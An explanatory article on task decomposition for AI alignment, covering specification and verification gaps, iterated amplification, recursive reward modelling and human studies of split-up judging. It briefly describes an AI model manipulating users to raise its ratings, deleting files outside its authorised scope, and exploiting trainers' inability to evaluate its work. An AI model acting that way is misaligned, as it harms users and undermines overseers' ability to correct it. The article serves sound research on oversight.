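# Aligning AI with human intentions by splitting tasks into parts

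## What does it mean to convey a goal by splitting up a task?

In AI alignment, task decomposition means dividing work into subtasks that somebody can decide, do or check separately. Researchers have proposed it for situations in which a person cannot fully specify what they want from an AI system, or cannot judge a large finished product. Suppose a person who cannot program asks an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, files or a command line) to build a website where people share recipes. The request leaves open who may post, whether somebody reviews recipes before they appear, and who removes one with dangerous advice on canning beans. It also leaves open whether closing a cook's account deletes her recipes and the comments other people left under them. The agent must also be careful about what it deletes while it works, because its folder may already hold files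 the person wants to keep.

The person's intent is everything they want from the task, including preferences and limits they have not stated. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic thinks its Claude models should behave, distinguishes the immediate desire (what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally), the final goal behind it, and background standards that the person might not mention even if someone asked about their final goals. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed presumably wants the code to stay in the same programming language, and would not think to say so.

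Every request leaves some choices open, but a request is underspecified only when the person cares about those choices. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, recall Borges's story of cartographers whose perfectly accurate map grew as large as the empire. A complete description of a picture would likewise approach the size of the picture. Their example is a request for an image of a family having breakfast. Nobody needs to specify the wood of the table unless the image is for a furniture catalogue, where the table matters more than the food. The trouble with a short request is often that it omits details that matter, and which details matter depends on a purpose the system may not know.

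For the recipe site, decomposition might split the work into accounts, posting, moderation, search and deletion. In recomposition, someone combines the results into a single working site. The rule about departing cooks then has to be compatible with the rule about other people's comments, even if the person decided them on different days.

### The two gaps

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" as an example of what a non-expert might type, and names two difficulties that follow. The specification gap is the difference between what people want and what they manage to say. It arises because they don't know which constraints exist or lack the time to list them. The verification gap arises when the finished product is too complex for the person to check efficiently. Someone who knows exactly how deletion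 should work may still be unable to tell, from reading the code or using the site for an afternoon, whether it really erases a recipe. An experienced engineer could check that easily and still have forgotten to consider what should happen when users leave the site.

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's statement of intended model behaviour, similarly distinguishes between kinds of failure. If a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, it has misunderstood the task. If it understands the task but gives a wrong medication dose, it has made an execution error. Misunderstandings of this kind arise from the specification gap. Execution errors can occur even when a request is perfectly specified, and they can go unnoticed because of the verification gap.

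Users can seldom specify a task fully at the start. According to *π-Bench* (2026), a test suite for personal-assistant agents, they usually begin with a short, goal-oriented prompt and refine their requirements as they see intermediate work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts agents' responses to missing details into asking the user, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed. Asking is not always the right choice. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects agents to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the world. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that on software tasks, performance often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows.

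There is some evidence of how much the gap affects current agents' performance. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 tasks to carry out in a web browser. Each model received every task five times, once in its original, carefully written form and four times in the words of simulated users with different backgrounds. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the simulated users' wording, a drop of 36%. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% of these concerned a requirement the user had left out. Unstated requirements do not explain the whole drop, because in about 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had raised and still got it wrong.

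### Why people misstate their goals

One explanation of the specification gap is that people forget things or struggle to put their wishes into words. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, add a cause that careful wording does not remove. People choose their instructions by predicting what the system will do with them. If they misunderstand the system, they give an instruction that would have worked on the system they imagined.

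Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a household robot that someone asks for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard because they are nearest. The person wanted good tea but either forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use bad leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the stated goal $G^H$ misaligned with the person's actual goal $G^*$ if the robot can actually carry out at least one sequence of actions whose end state satisfies $G^H$ but not $G^*$. A stated goal can therefore be misaligned even if the robot happens to pick a good plan.

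On this account, a robot that asks "are you sure that is all you want?" will be told yes even when the person has left something out, because the omission reflects what the person believes about the task. Nobody specifies that tea should contain water, since nobody imagines making it any other way. But the person can answer a question about that one detail, such as "would you mind if the tea had no water in it?" This is an argument for splitting, because a person who cannot list everything in $G^*$ may still recognise each item when asked about it separately.

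Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this into a procedure that uses a second kind of splitting, done by the person. Suppose the person also supplies a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves, make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so it cannot follow the plan, but the plan is still quite good evidence of what the person wants. The robot simulates the plan in a model of what the person believes about the robot, which gives the end state the person expects. The true goal must be some part of that state, which includes good tea but also a ladder that has moved. If the robot can bring about every fact in the expected state, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about single facts, beginning with those whose answers it estimates to be most informative. It rates a fact as likelier to belong to the goal if wanting it would explain why the person's plan is longer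 than the stated goal requires. Fetching the ladder, for example, suggests that the person wants the good leaves, since leaves at the bottom of the cupboard would not require one. The questions stop when the person insists on something impossible, or when the robot finds a plan that achieves every fact the person has confirmed and every fact it has not yet asked about.

In the tea example this took 4.2 questions on average. The procedure needed no questions for 13 of 25 standard planning problems from five domains. It saved few questions in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, where one problem had 7 facts to ask about and the procedure asked about 6.4 of them on average. These tests involved no people. A program that always knew the true goal answered for the user, and the robot had an exact model of the user's beliefs, which no deployed agent has.

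In a companion paper, *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend the argument with an example in which one switch leads to a safe state, another leads to an unsafe one, and a supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function (a numerical score for the system to maximise) that she would accept as correct therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. There is no "true" objective that a better method could extract. The outcome she expects still applies to the real machine, and Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the system should aim for that.

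It is less clear whether language models can do this sort of reasoning. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a banking chatbot to pay their rent, expecting a credit-card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot empties their current account at once and triggers overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan gave openly available models planning problems with some of the user's goals hidden, together with the user's plan. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about their habits because the prompt told them to name the goals. When the models were told to ask questions, and another model answered in the user's place, the results were mixed. Gemma-4-26B went from getting 13% of Blocksworld problems entirely right to 42%. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% on a set about planetary rovers, and across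 the domains far more of its answers than before included goals the user did not have. The gains are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the model standing in for the user often just recited the list of goals.

### Three jobs for splitting

Besides drawing out what the person wants, splitting a task can make the work easier to judge, since a person who cannot assess a whole website may be able to assess its sign-up page. Splitting can also limit what the agent may do. The person can give the agent access only to what each subtask needs, or require it to stop before an irreversible step, such as sending an email or deleting a file. What a person permits an agent to read or change for a task is called the authorised scope.

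Arguments for decomposition sometimes move from one of these jobs to another, but an agent can do one well and still fail at the others. If the agent asks good questions and writes down exactly the right rule for departing cooks, the person still cannot tell whether the code follows it. Every page can pass a check that the person understands and trusts, but the site will still do the wrong thing if nobody raised the matter of departing cooks. An agent could also get both the rule and the checks right, yet clear a folder of family photographs to make room for the site's images. That would be an out-of-scope action, one outside what the person permitted, even if it helped to finish the job. An agent that stays within its own folder avoids this problem but can still build the wrong site.

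A case from PersonaCUABench shows that an agent can satisfy a user without completing the task. A simulated older user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. One agent stopped before sending the offer. The automatic checker expected a sent offer and marked the task as failed, but the user rated the result five out of five. Stops like this, which users had requested and the checker counted as failures, made up 11.2% of the runs that lost points. Agents also completed tasks without fully satisfying users. When they completed everything in the original task, the simulated users gave the top rating in only 62.7% of cases, compared with 84.1% when the request came in its original wording. Because a model played the users, those ratings are only a rough guide to how real people would feel, but Li and colleagues have good reason to measure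 completion and satisfaction separately.

Scalable oversight is a research field that looks for ways to let people supervise AI work they could not do or check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can also act faster than anyone can review. Many proposals in the field rely on splitting tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that these proposals generally divide a task that people judge badly into subtasks they judge better, have people check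 those, and use their verdicts to judge the whole. Some subtasks will still call for judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the original task, and Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how far this holds for research on AI alignment. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

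### When the splitting happens, and who does it

A task can be split while developers train a model or while someone uses it. In training, people's answers and judgements about the parts change the model, so they affect how it handles later requests from other people. In use, they direct one piece of work and may leave the model unchanged. A mistake made in training can therefore affect everyone's recipe sites, rather than just one.

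M R and colleagues split image descriptions into parts to train an assistant. They had one model break each very detailed description into single details, then hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. In 456 sessions, 76 people used the trained assistant and the untrained original. With the trained one, they matched reference images better and answered fewer questions. These people had a picture to describe, whereas the owner of a recipe site has none and may discover a preference only when asked about it. Iterated amplification, an older proposal, also splits tasks to train a model, which learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that model.

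The same procedure can serve both purposes. Zhou and colleagues have a model draft a requirement tree, a branching list of the decisions a task involves, and ask the user about them one at a time. They tested this as a way to direct a single project. They then trained the questioning model on how a simulated user, played by another model, reacted to its questions.

Their method also shows that the person and the model can split up the task together. The model drafts the tree, the person answers its questions, and the model then adds, changes or removes branches. In the tea example, the person did the splitting alone by writing a plan, and the plan contained their mistakes about the robot as well as their wishes. Leaving the splitting to the model avoids that problem, but then the model decides which questions the person never hears. Sharing the work reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.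 Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding, so that the system steadily settles on the wrong objective. If an early answer leads the model to conclude that the recipe site is for one family, it may drop the branch on moderation, and the owner, who had strangers in mind, won't get a question that would reveal the error.

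## How does iterated amplification train a model without a stated objective?

A model drafts a requirement tree, but in iterated amplification a person splits the task and a model is trained on the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks so large that no single person can do them or judge an attempt at them.

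To train a model, developers need a training signal, which measures how well the model is doing. A program can supply one for Go, because the rules settle who won, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs by doing the task or judging the model's attempt. It is harder to get a signal for designing a city's transit system, because one person cannot take in enough to judge a proposal and waiting to see how it turns out takes years. Developers can fall back on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable model may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

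OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, says that a person must be able to break any piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and do the very small pieces herself. She doesn't have to state an objective or do the whole task. For example, someone defending a computer network could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces would be questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

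### The training procedure

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert $H$ and the model in training $X$. $H$ works with several copies of $X$, and the combined system is called $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. Given a question $Q$, $H$ asks a subquestion $Q_1$ and a copy of $X$ returns an answer $A_1$. $H$ reads it, asks $Q_2$, and continues for a fixed number of rounds before giving a final answer $A$. $X$ then learns to produce $A$ directly from $Q$. As $X$ improves, it helps $H$ more, so the combined system gives better answers for $X$ to imitate.

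People are too slow to produce all the training data this way, so a further model, $H'$, learns to imitate $H$. It has to learn only how to choose the next subquestion and how to turn the subanswers into an answer. Four processes run in parallel:

1. $H$ answers sampled questions with the help of $X$, and the system stores each transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. $H'$ trains on the transcripts to predict the subquestions and final answers that $H$ gave.
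3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$ and answers many more questions with the help of $X$, which yields pairs $(Q, A)$.
4. $X$ trains on those pairs by supervised learning, which here means learning to predict $A$ when given $Q$.

The person must stay involved even after $H'$ has learned to imitate $H$. As $X$ changes, it produces kinds of subanswers that were not in the earlier transcripts, so $H'$ needs new examples of how $H$ responds to them.

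At the start, $X$ answers at random, so $H$ gets nonsense from her assistants and can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then rely on $X$ for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns to answer next. At each point, $H$ and $X$ together are modestly better than $X$ alone.

The method can also handle material that $H$ could never read in full. If $H$ is asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, she may be able to split the question without reading the document, and keep splitting the parts until each depends on a few isolated facts. In the experiments, $X$ processed the whole context, while $H$ and $H'$ saw only questions and answers about it.

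### A worked example

One of the tasks in the paper is small enough to do by hand. A permutation $\sigma$ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. $\sigma^k(x)$ is where you end up if you start at $x$ and apply the rule $k$ times. Take eight items and the rule 1→4→2→7→3→8→5→6→1. $H$ can look up any single step, such as $\sigma(3) = 8$, and always gets the correct answer. For anything longer she splits the question in half:

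$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

Suppose the question is $\sigma^5(1)$. Since $5 = 2 \times 2 + 1$, $k$ is 2. $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$ and gets 2, then asks for $\sigma^2(2)$ and gets 3. She looks up $\sigma(3)$ and answers 8. Following the arrows one at a time from 1 gives 4, 2, 7, 3, 8, which confirms her answer. $X$ then trains on the pair "$\sigma^5(1)$, 8" and eventually answers such questions without going through the steps.

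$H$ can work out second and third powers from look-ups alone, so the combined system gets these right almost from the start. Once $X$ has learned them, $H$ can work out the fourth to seventh powers, then the eighth to fifteenth, and so on up to the sixty-third. Mistakes in lower powers can also carry over to higher ones. If $X$ had wrongly given 7 for $\sigma^2(1)$, $H$ would have used it to get $\sigma^2(7) = 8$ and then $\sigma(8) = 5$, and $X$ would have trained on 5 as the correct answer.

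No one told $X$ that the fifth power of 1 is 8, or rewarded it for being right. If $H$ always forgot the last look-up for odd powers, she would answer 3, which is the fourth power, and $X$ would learn that instead. Nothing in training would reveal the mistake, because Christiano and colleagues made the problems harder whenever $X$ predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data, and $H'$ and $X$ produced those answers together. So $X$ learns whatever function results from how $H$ splits questions and combines answers, and in this sense the objective is implicit.

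Christiano and colleagues compare the method with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by imitating its own look-ahead search. The two procedures are very similar, but AlphaZero searches for winning moves, and the rules of the game define what counts as a win. Iterated amplification has no such outside standard, so if $H$ splits questions badly, there is no final score by which to correct her.

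### Where value judgements enter

Questions about a permutation have right answers that don't depend on what $H$ thinks. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider choosing between two designs for a public transit system, a task with no such answer. A model trained to imitate people's judgments would reproduce their mistakes, which may be large. Training on the long-run results of transit systems instead would mean waiting about ten years for each new piece of data.

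$H$ could instead ask which design is more useful, what each would cost in total, and what might go wrong. Each question splits further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, how many people it can carry, and how often it breaks down. Cost includes building the system, maintaining it, and the disruption during construction. Much of this is factual, although some is hard to find out. But $H$ also has to weigh costs now against costs later. Part of that depends on interest rates and on what else the money could earn, which an analyst can estimate. The rest depends on how much people care about the present compared with the future, which research into interest rates can't settle.

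Suppose the subanswers show that one design carries more passengers and the other reaches a district with no other service. $H$ has to choose between them, and her choice goes into the transcript. $H'$ learns to choose as she did, and $X$ learns from $H'$. She never has to write down how many passengers an isolated district is worth, and she probably couldn't. As in the tea example, a person can often decide a particular case without being able to state the general rule.

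Answering the lower-level questions also requires value judgements. For each group of passengers, somebody must decide which considerations matter most, such as reliability, cost or the choice of routes. By the time $H$ reads that a design "serves the north badly", a copy of $X$ has already made that decision. If training has gone well, the copy decided as $H$ would have, because $X$ learned from her answers to similar questions. But $X$ learns about her values only through the questions she asks. If she never thinks to ask about passengers in wheelchairs, her transcripts won't show how much their access matters to her.

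Christiano and colleagues discuss an alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, which is meant to infer what people want from how they behave. For a task beyond human scale, it would have to predict what people would prefer if they could think the whole task through, which requires an accurate model of human thinking. Iterated amplification doesn't need such a model because the person makes the judgements herself, one piece at a time. Christiano and colleagues hope that $X$ will learn these judgements as it learns to make sophisticated decisions, but they did not test this, since their experiments involved no value judgements.

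### The five experiments

The experiments used five algorithmic tasks, each with a large set of facts and questions about those facts. Christiano and colleagues reported how many times each run consulted $H$ on how to split a question.

| Task | What $X$ has to find | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where an item ends up after as many as 63 steps | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
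| Union find | the label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

They also trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and needed, at worst, modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system first had to produce an answer to learn from. This meant calling $X$ and $H'$ between three and ten times, and each answer was then used for about ten rounds of training.

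The method reduces the expert's labour. $X$ still trained on 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 problems each, with many questions per problem, but $H'$ generated the answers. Learning to split a question in half is far easier than learning to solve it, so between 6,000 and 24,000 expert demonstrations per task were enough. Christiano and colleagues expect this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, but they also expect those tasks to need many more demonstrations, since imitating a person comparing transit systems, for example, might require a high-quality language model.

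In all five tasks, a hand-coded algorithm played the part of $H$ and split questions correctly and consistently. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits that people would produce. OpenAI explained that using a human would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later. Its subsequent work on summarising whole books involved people.

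Another simplification is in the choice of training questions. $X$ has to train on the questions people care about and on every kind of subquestion $H$ might ask. This was easy for permutations, where a question about a power splits into questions about smaller powers. In a realistic task, the designers would have to work out in advance which subquestions might come up and how often $X$ should practise each kind.

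### Does the team have to be much better than its members?

Iterated amplification depends on $H$ being able to coordinate several copies of $X$ so that together they do better than one. The improvement can be small. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together perform 10% better than a single copy, $X$ can still learn from their answers, and the next team starts from a better $X$.

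$X$ can learn even when $H$ barely splits the problem, as in the shortest-path task. To find the first step on the way from $x$ to $y$, $H$ asks $X$ for that step, then gets a second candidate by asking $X$ again or picking a random neighbour of $x$. She checks that both candidates are neighbours of $x$, asks $X$ which is closer to $y$, and returns that one. Early in training, when $X$'s suggestions are mostly useless, the result is little better than a random neighbour. But it improves on a poor guess often enough for $X$ to learn something, so its next guesses are better.

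Christiano and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of $X$ should be easier to coordinate, since each trains only to answer the question it is given. They can also work one after another, which matters because many problems are hard to divide among people working at the same time. The idea that hard thinking can be broken up in this way is called the factored cognition hypothesis.

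However, the argument requires the gains to continue. Once $H$ cannot think of a subquestion whose answer would help, $X$ has nothing better to imitate. Splitting a question also cannot supply missing facts. In the experiments, $H$ could look up the basic facts and always got correct answers, but a transit planner has to estimate how many people would ride a line that does not exist yet.

Relying on people to split tasks may also limit amplification. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, argue that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and propose training a model to do it. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested that a sophisticated $X$ might take over finding useful subquestions. That would save labour, but $H$ conveys what she wants partly through the questions she chooses to ask. The more of these questions $X$ chooses,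 the more the outcome depends on whether $X$ has already learned what she cares about.

### What happens to the split after training

If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating the work of an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. With three subquestions per question and ten levels of splitting, the team would have to answer 59,049 questions at the bottom level. Nobody has to assemble this team, because each round of training splits a question only once and uses $X$ to answer the subquestions.

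Christiano and colleagues describe splitting a task into parts as an artefact of training that the procedure discards at the end, and they expect the trained model generally to use a different method. They consider this important because splitting an interesting problem and solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. None of the five splits was efficient when used directly as an algorithm.

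This makes the model's work harder to check. A person who uses a requirement tree can trace a feature of the recipe site back to the decision that led to it, but a model trained by iterated amplification gives an answer without a tree. Even someone who has read every transcript and agrees with every split knows what $X$ learned to imitate, but not how it arrives at its answers or what it will do with a question unlike those in training.

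### Recursive reward modelling

A few weeks after the paper on iterated amplification, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting up the judging of work instead. In ordinary reward modelling, people judge what an agent does, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to score well on that model. This works only if people can judge the results. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an agent $A_1$ on something they can judge unaided. Later, when they train agent $A_k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps them judge $A_k$'s work, for example by summarising it or checking part of it.

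Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole novel to give a single judgement, which is slow and expensive. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train assistants for them by reward modelling too. The author agent can write in any order and by any method, because the person has split up only the assessment.

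Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Christiano and colleagues had suspected that developers would do something similar in many important applications, learning a reward function from the combined system and training $X$ to maximise it.

The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this with problems in computer science such as finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. With known methods the search can take exponentially long, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. In logical notation, an agent trained by reward modelling looks for an $x$ that makes $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$ true, where $\varphi$ is the person's judgement. With an assistant, the formula becomes $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$. For software,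 this could mean that there is a program $x$ such that, whatever bug $y$ the assistant alleges, the person can see that the program is still acceptable. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier than answering again.

The split also has to be exhaustive. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. The novel, for example, could be well paced and correctly spelled but contain passages copied from another author. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the assessment and another point out what the split omits. This should help with aspects that either agent can recognise as missing, but it is less clear that it would help with a preference the person has never mentioned.

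They left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. If training could keep the errors small, one could argue that the whole series is trustworthy, as in a proof by induction, because each trustworthy agent makes it possible to train the next. In a talk several years later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) pointed out that past the first levels the assistant does work that people cannot check directly, so it becomes hard to know when to trust it. A model might also be better than its trainers at recognising when they cannot yet evaluate a task, and conclude that it can do whatever it wants.

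### Has any developer used either method at scale?

No developer appears to have reported training a widely used model with either method. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, reviews the wider effort to have AI help people evaluate AI work and calls the results promising but mixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this kind of oversight as a research programme. It presents debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, as the most promising method, and states that applying the methods to tasks where AI may surpass people is a crucial step.

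Developers have built parts of recursive reward modelling, though. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), including Leike, trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to hide bugs in the code, to test whether critiques found them, and trained the critic on the contractors' ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each review. This amounts to a single level of the scheme, in which people use reward modelling to train an assistant that then helps them judge another model's work.

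The evidence that the assistant improved people's judgement is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second contractor preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help over unaided ones more than 60% of the time. Jain and colleagues object that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. That is roughly true of the number of bugs caught, but the teams invented fewer bugs, which matters if the critiques will be used to train another model. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to bring such critics into its process for collecting human ratings, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT had not been suitable for deployment.

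Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025 its successor at OpenAI, an automated code reviewer, was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every one made inside it. It is mainly meant to review code that people and models want to add to a project, rather than to help people train the next model. Trębacz and colleagues keep it separate from the automated checks used to reward models during training. Those checks can tolerate more false alarms and use extra information about what the task requires, while a deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete specification.

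The closest published relative of recursive reward modelling is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in which Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to write mathematical proofs. They first had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to predict the scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that did not exist, so they had experts score its critiques too, and trained another model to judge whether the cited errors were real. They then used the verifier's scores as rewards for the proof-writing model. As the proofs became harder to check, the verifier's critiques helped people score new ones, and those scores improved the verifier. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

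Shao and colleagues do not call this recursive reward modelling, and an important difference is that automated scoring entirely replaced the human annotators in the last two rounds of training, although its scores agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. In recursive reward modelling as Leike and colleagues described it, a person judges every new agent but does a shrinking share of the work. Mai and colleagues criticise the method for removing people after the first round, which is not quite accurate, but the criticism fits the mathematics system better. Removing people may do little harm in mathematics, because what counts as a valid proof doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. With transit systems, it would mean that people no longer supplied the value judgements.

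An AI assistant can make people's judgement worse. Jain and colleagues had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when people judged only the cases where the fact-checker was unsure, and saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Even the evidence alone stopped helping as they gained practice. Recursive reward modelling would need assistance that works at every level, and this study tested only one level of a fairly simple task.

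In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that developers could still read and understand what their models produced, and that many current methods would not work the same way once they couldn't. Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success can't be measured reliably, for much of 2025 and had made little progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks Anthropic had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, which left its techniques with little to improve.

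## Do smaller pieces help people judge and correct AI work?

The experiments on iterated amplification involved no people, so they could not show whether people judge work better when it is split into pieces. Researchers have since tested this with people, using novels, medical papers, computer programs, chatbot replies and the work of web-browsing agents.

### Judging a book in passages

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, using feedback from labellers who had not read them. Their method was a form of amplification with a fixed split, because a simple program decided where to cut the text.

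The program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages at the bottom, about 20 summaries of summaries above them, and usually two further levels. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, for some context on the story so far.

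Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of its summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The labellers looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and at the higher levels they also wanted larger themes rather than a list of events. But they judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the bottom. A labeller could therefore correctly approve a summary that faithfully repeated earlier mistakes. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when the summaries were confusing, but the models of the time could not take in enough text to do the same.

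The split saved labellers a lot of time. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Reading a single passage took about two and a half minutes, after which writing a summary took four minutes, or comparing two summaries took a minute and a half. Higher-level tasks took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent on 100,000 of these small judgements would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books. They did not train a second model on whole-book judgements, so they could not measure how the split affected the quality of the summaries.

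They tested the finished model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average it did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events. They confused characters and sometimes missed the point of the book. For example, one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

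Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because they contained the errors of every level below. These errors made judging harder too. Labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the upper pieces were easy to judge only if the lower ones were good. But someone who doubted a fact in the final summary could often trace it through the levels to the original passage.

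GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, less than 2% of a typical novel, so it needed books to be split up as much as the labellers did. Today's leading models can summarise a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the split. But people read no faster than before, so anyone who wants to know whether a summary has left out something important must spend 12 hours reading the book, trust the model, or find a way to check the summary in parts.

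### Finding the step that failed

Splitting a task can also help someone who knows an answer is wrong find out why. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method used at Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI assistant for reading scientific papers. A developer starts with a crude split of the task, runs it on papers for which the correct answers are known, and looks through a record of every step to find the one that failed. The developer then splits that step further, or rewrites its instructions, and runs everything again.

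One task was to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The first version had two steps: pick the most relevant paragraph, then answer from it. It missed the placebo in 14 trials, and the record showed that this was always because the first step had not found the passage that most clearly mentioned one. The developers therefore had the model answer the question for each paragraph separately and combine the answers. Accuracy on whether there was a placebo rose from 71% to 98%. With a better way of gathering relevant paragraphs, accuracy in describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, although this test used only 20 papers.

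On a second task, reporting how well patients had kept to their treatment, accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. The developers then applied the same improved steps to questions about papers on language technology, and accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. Better selection of paragraphs brought accuracy on these questions to 55%, and adding worked examples to the model's instructions accounted for the rest, so not all of the improvement came from splitting.

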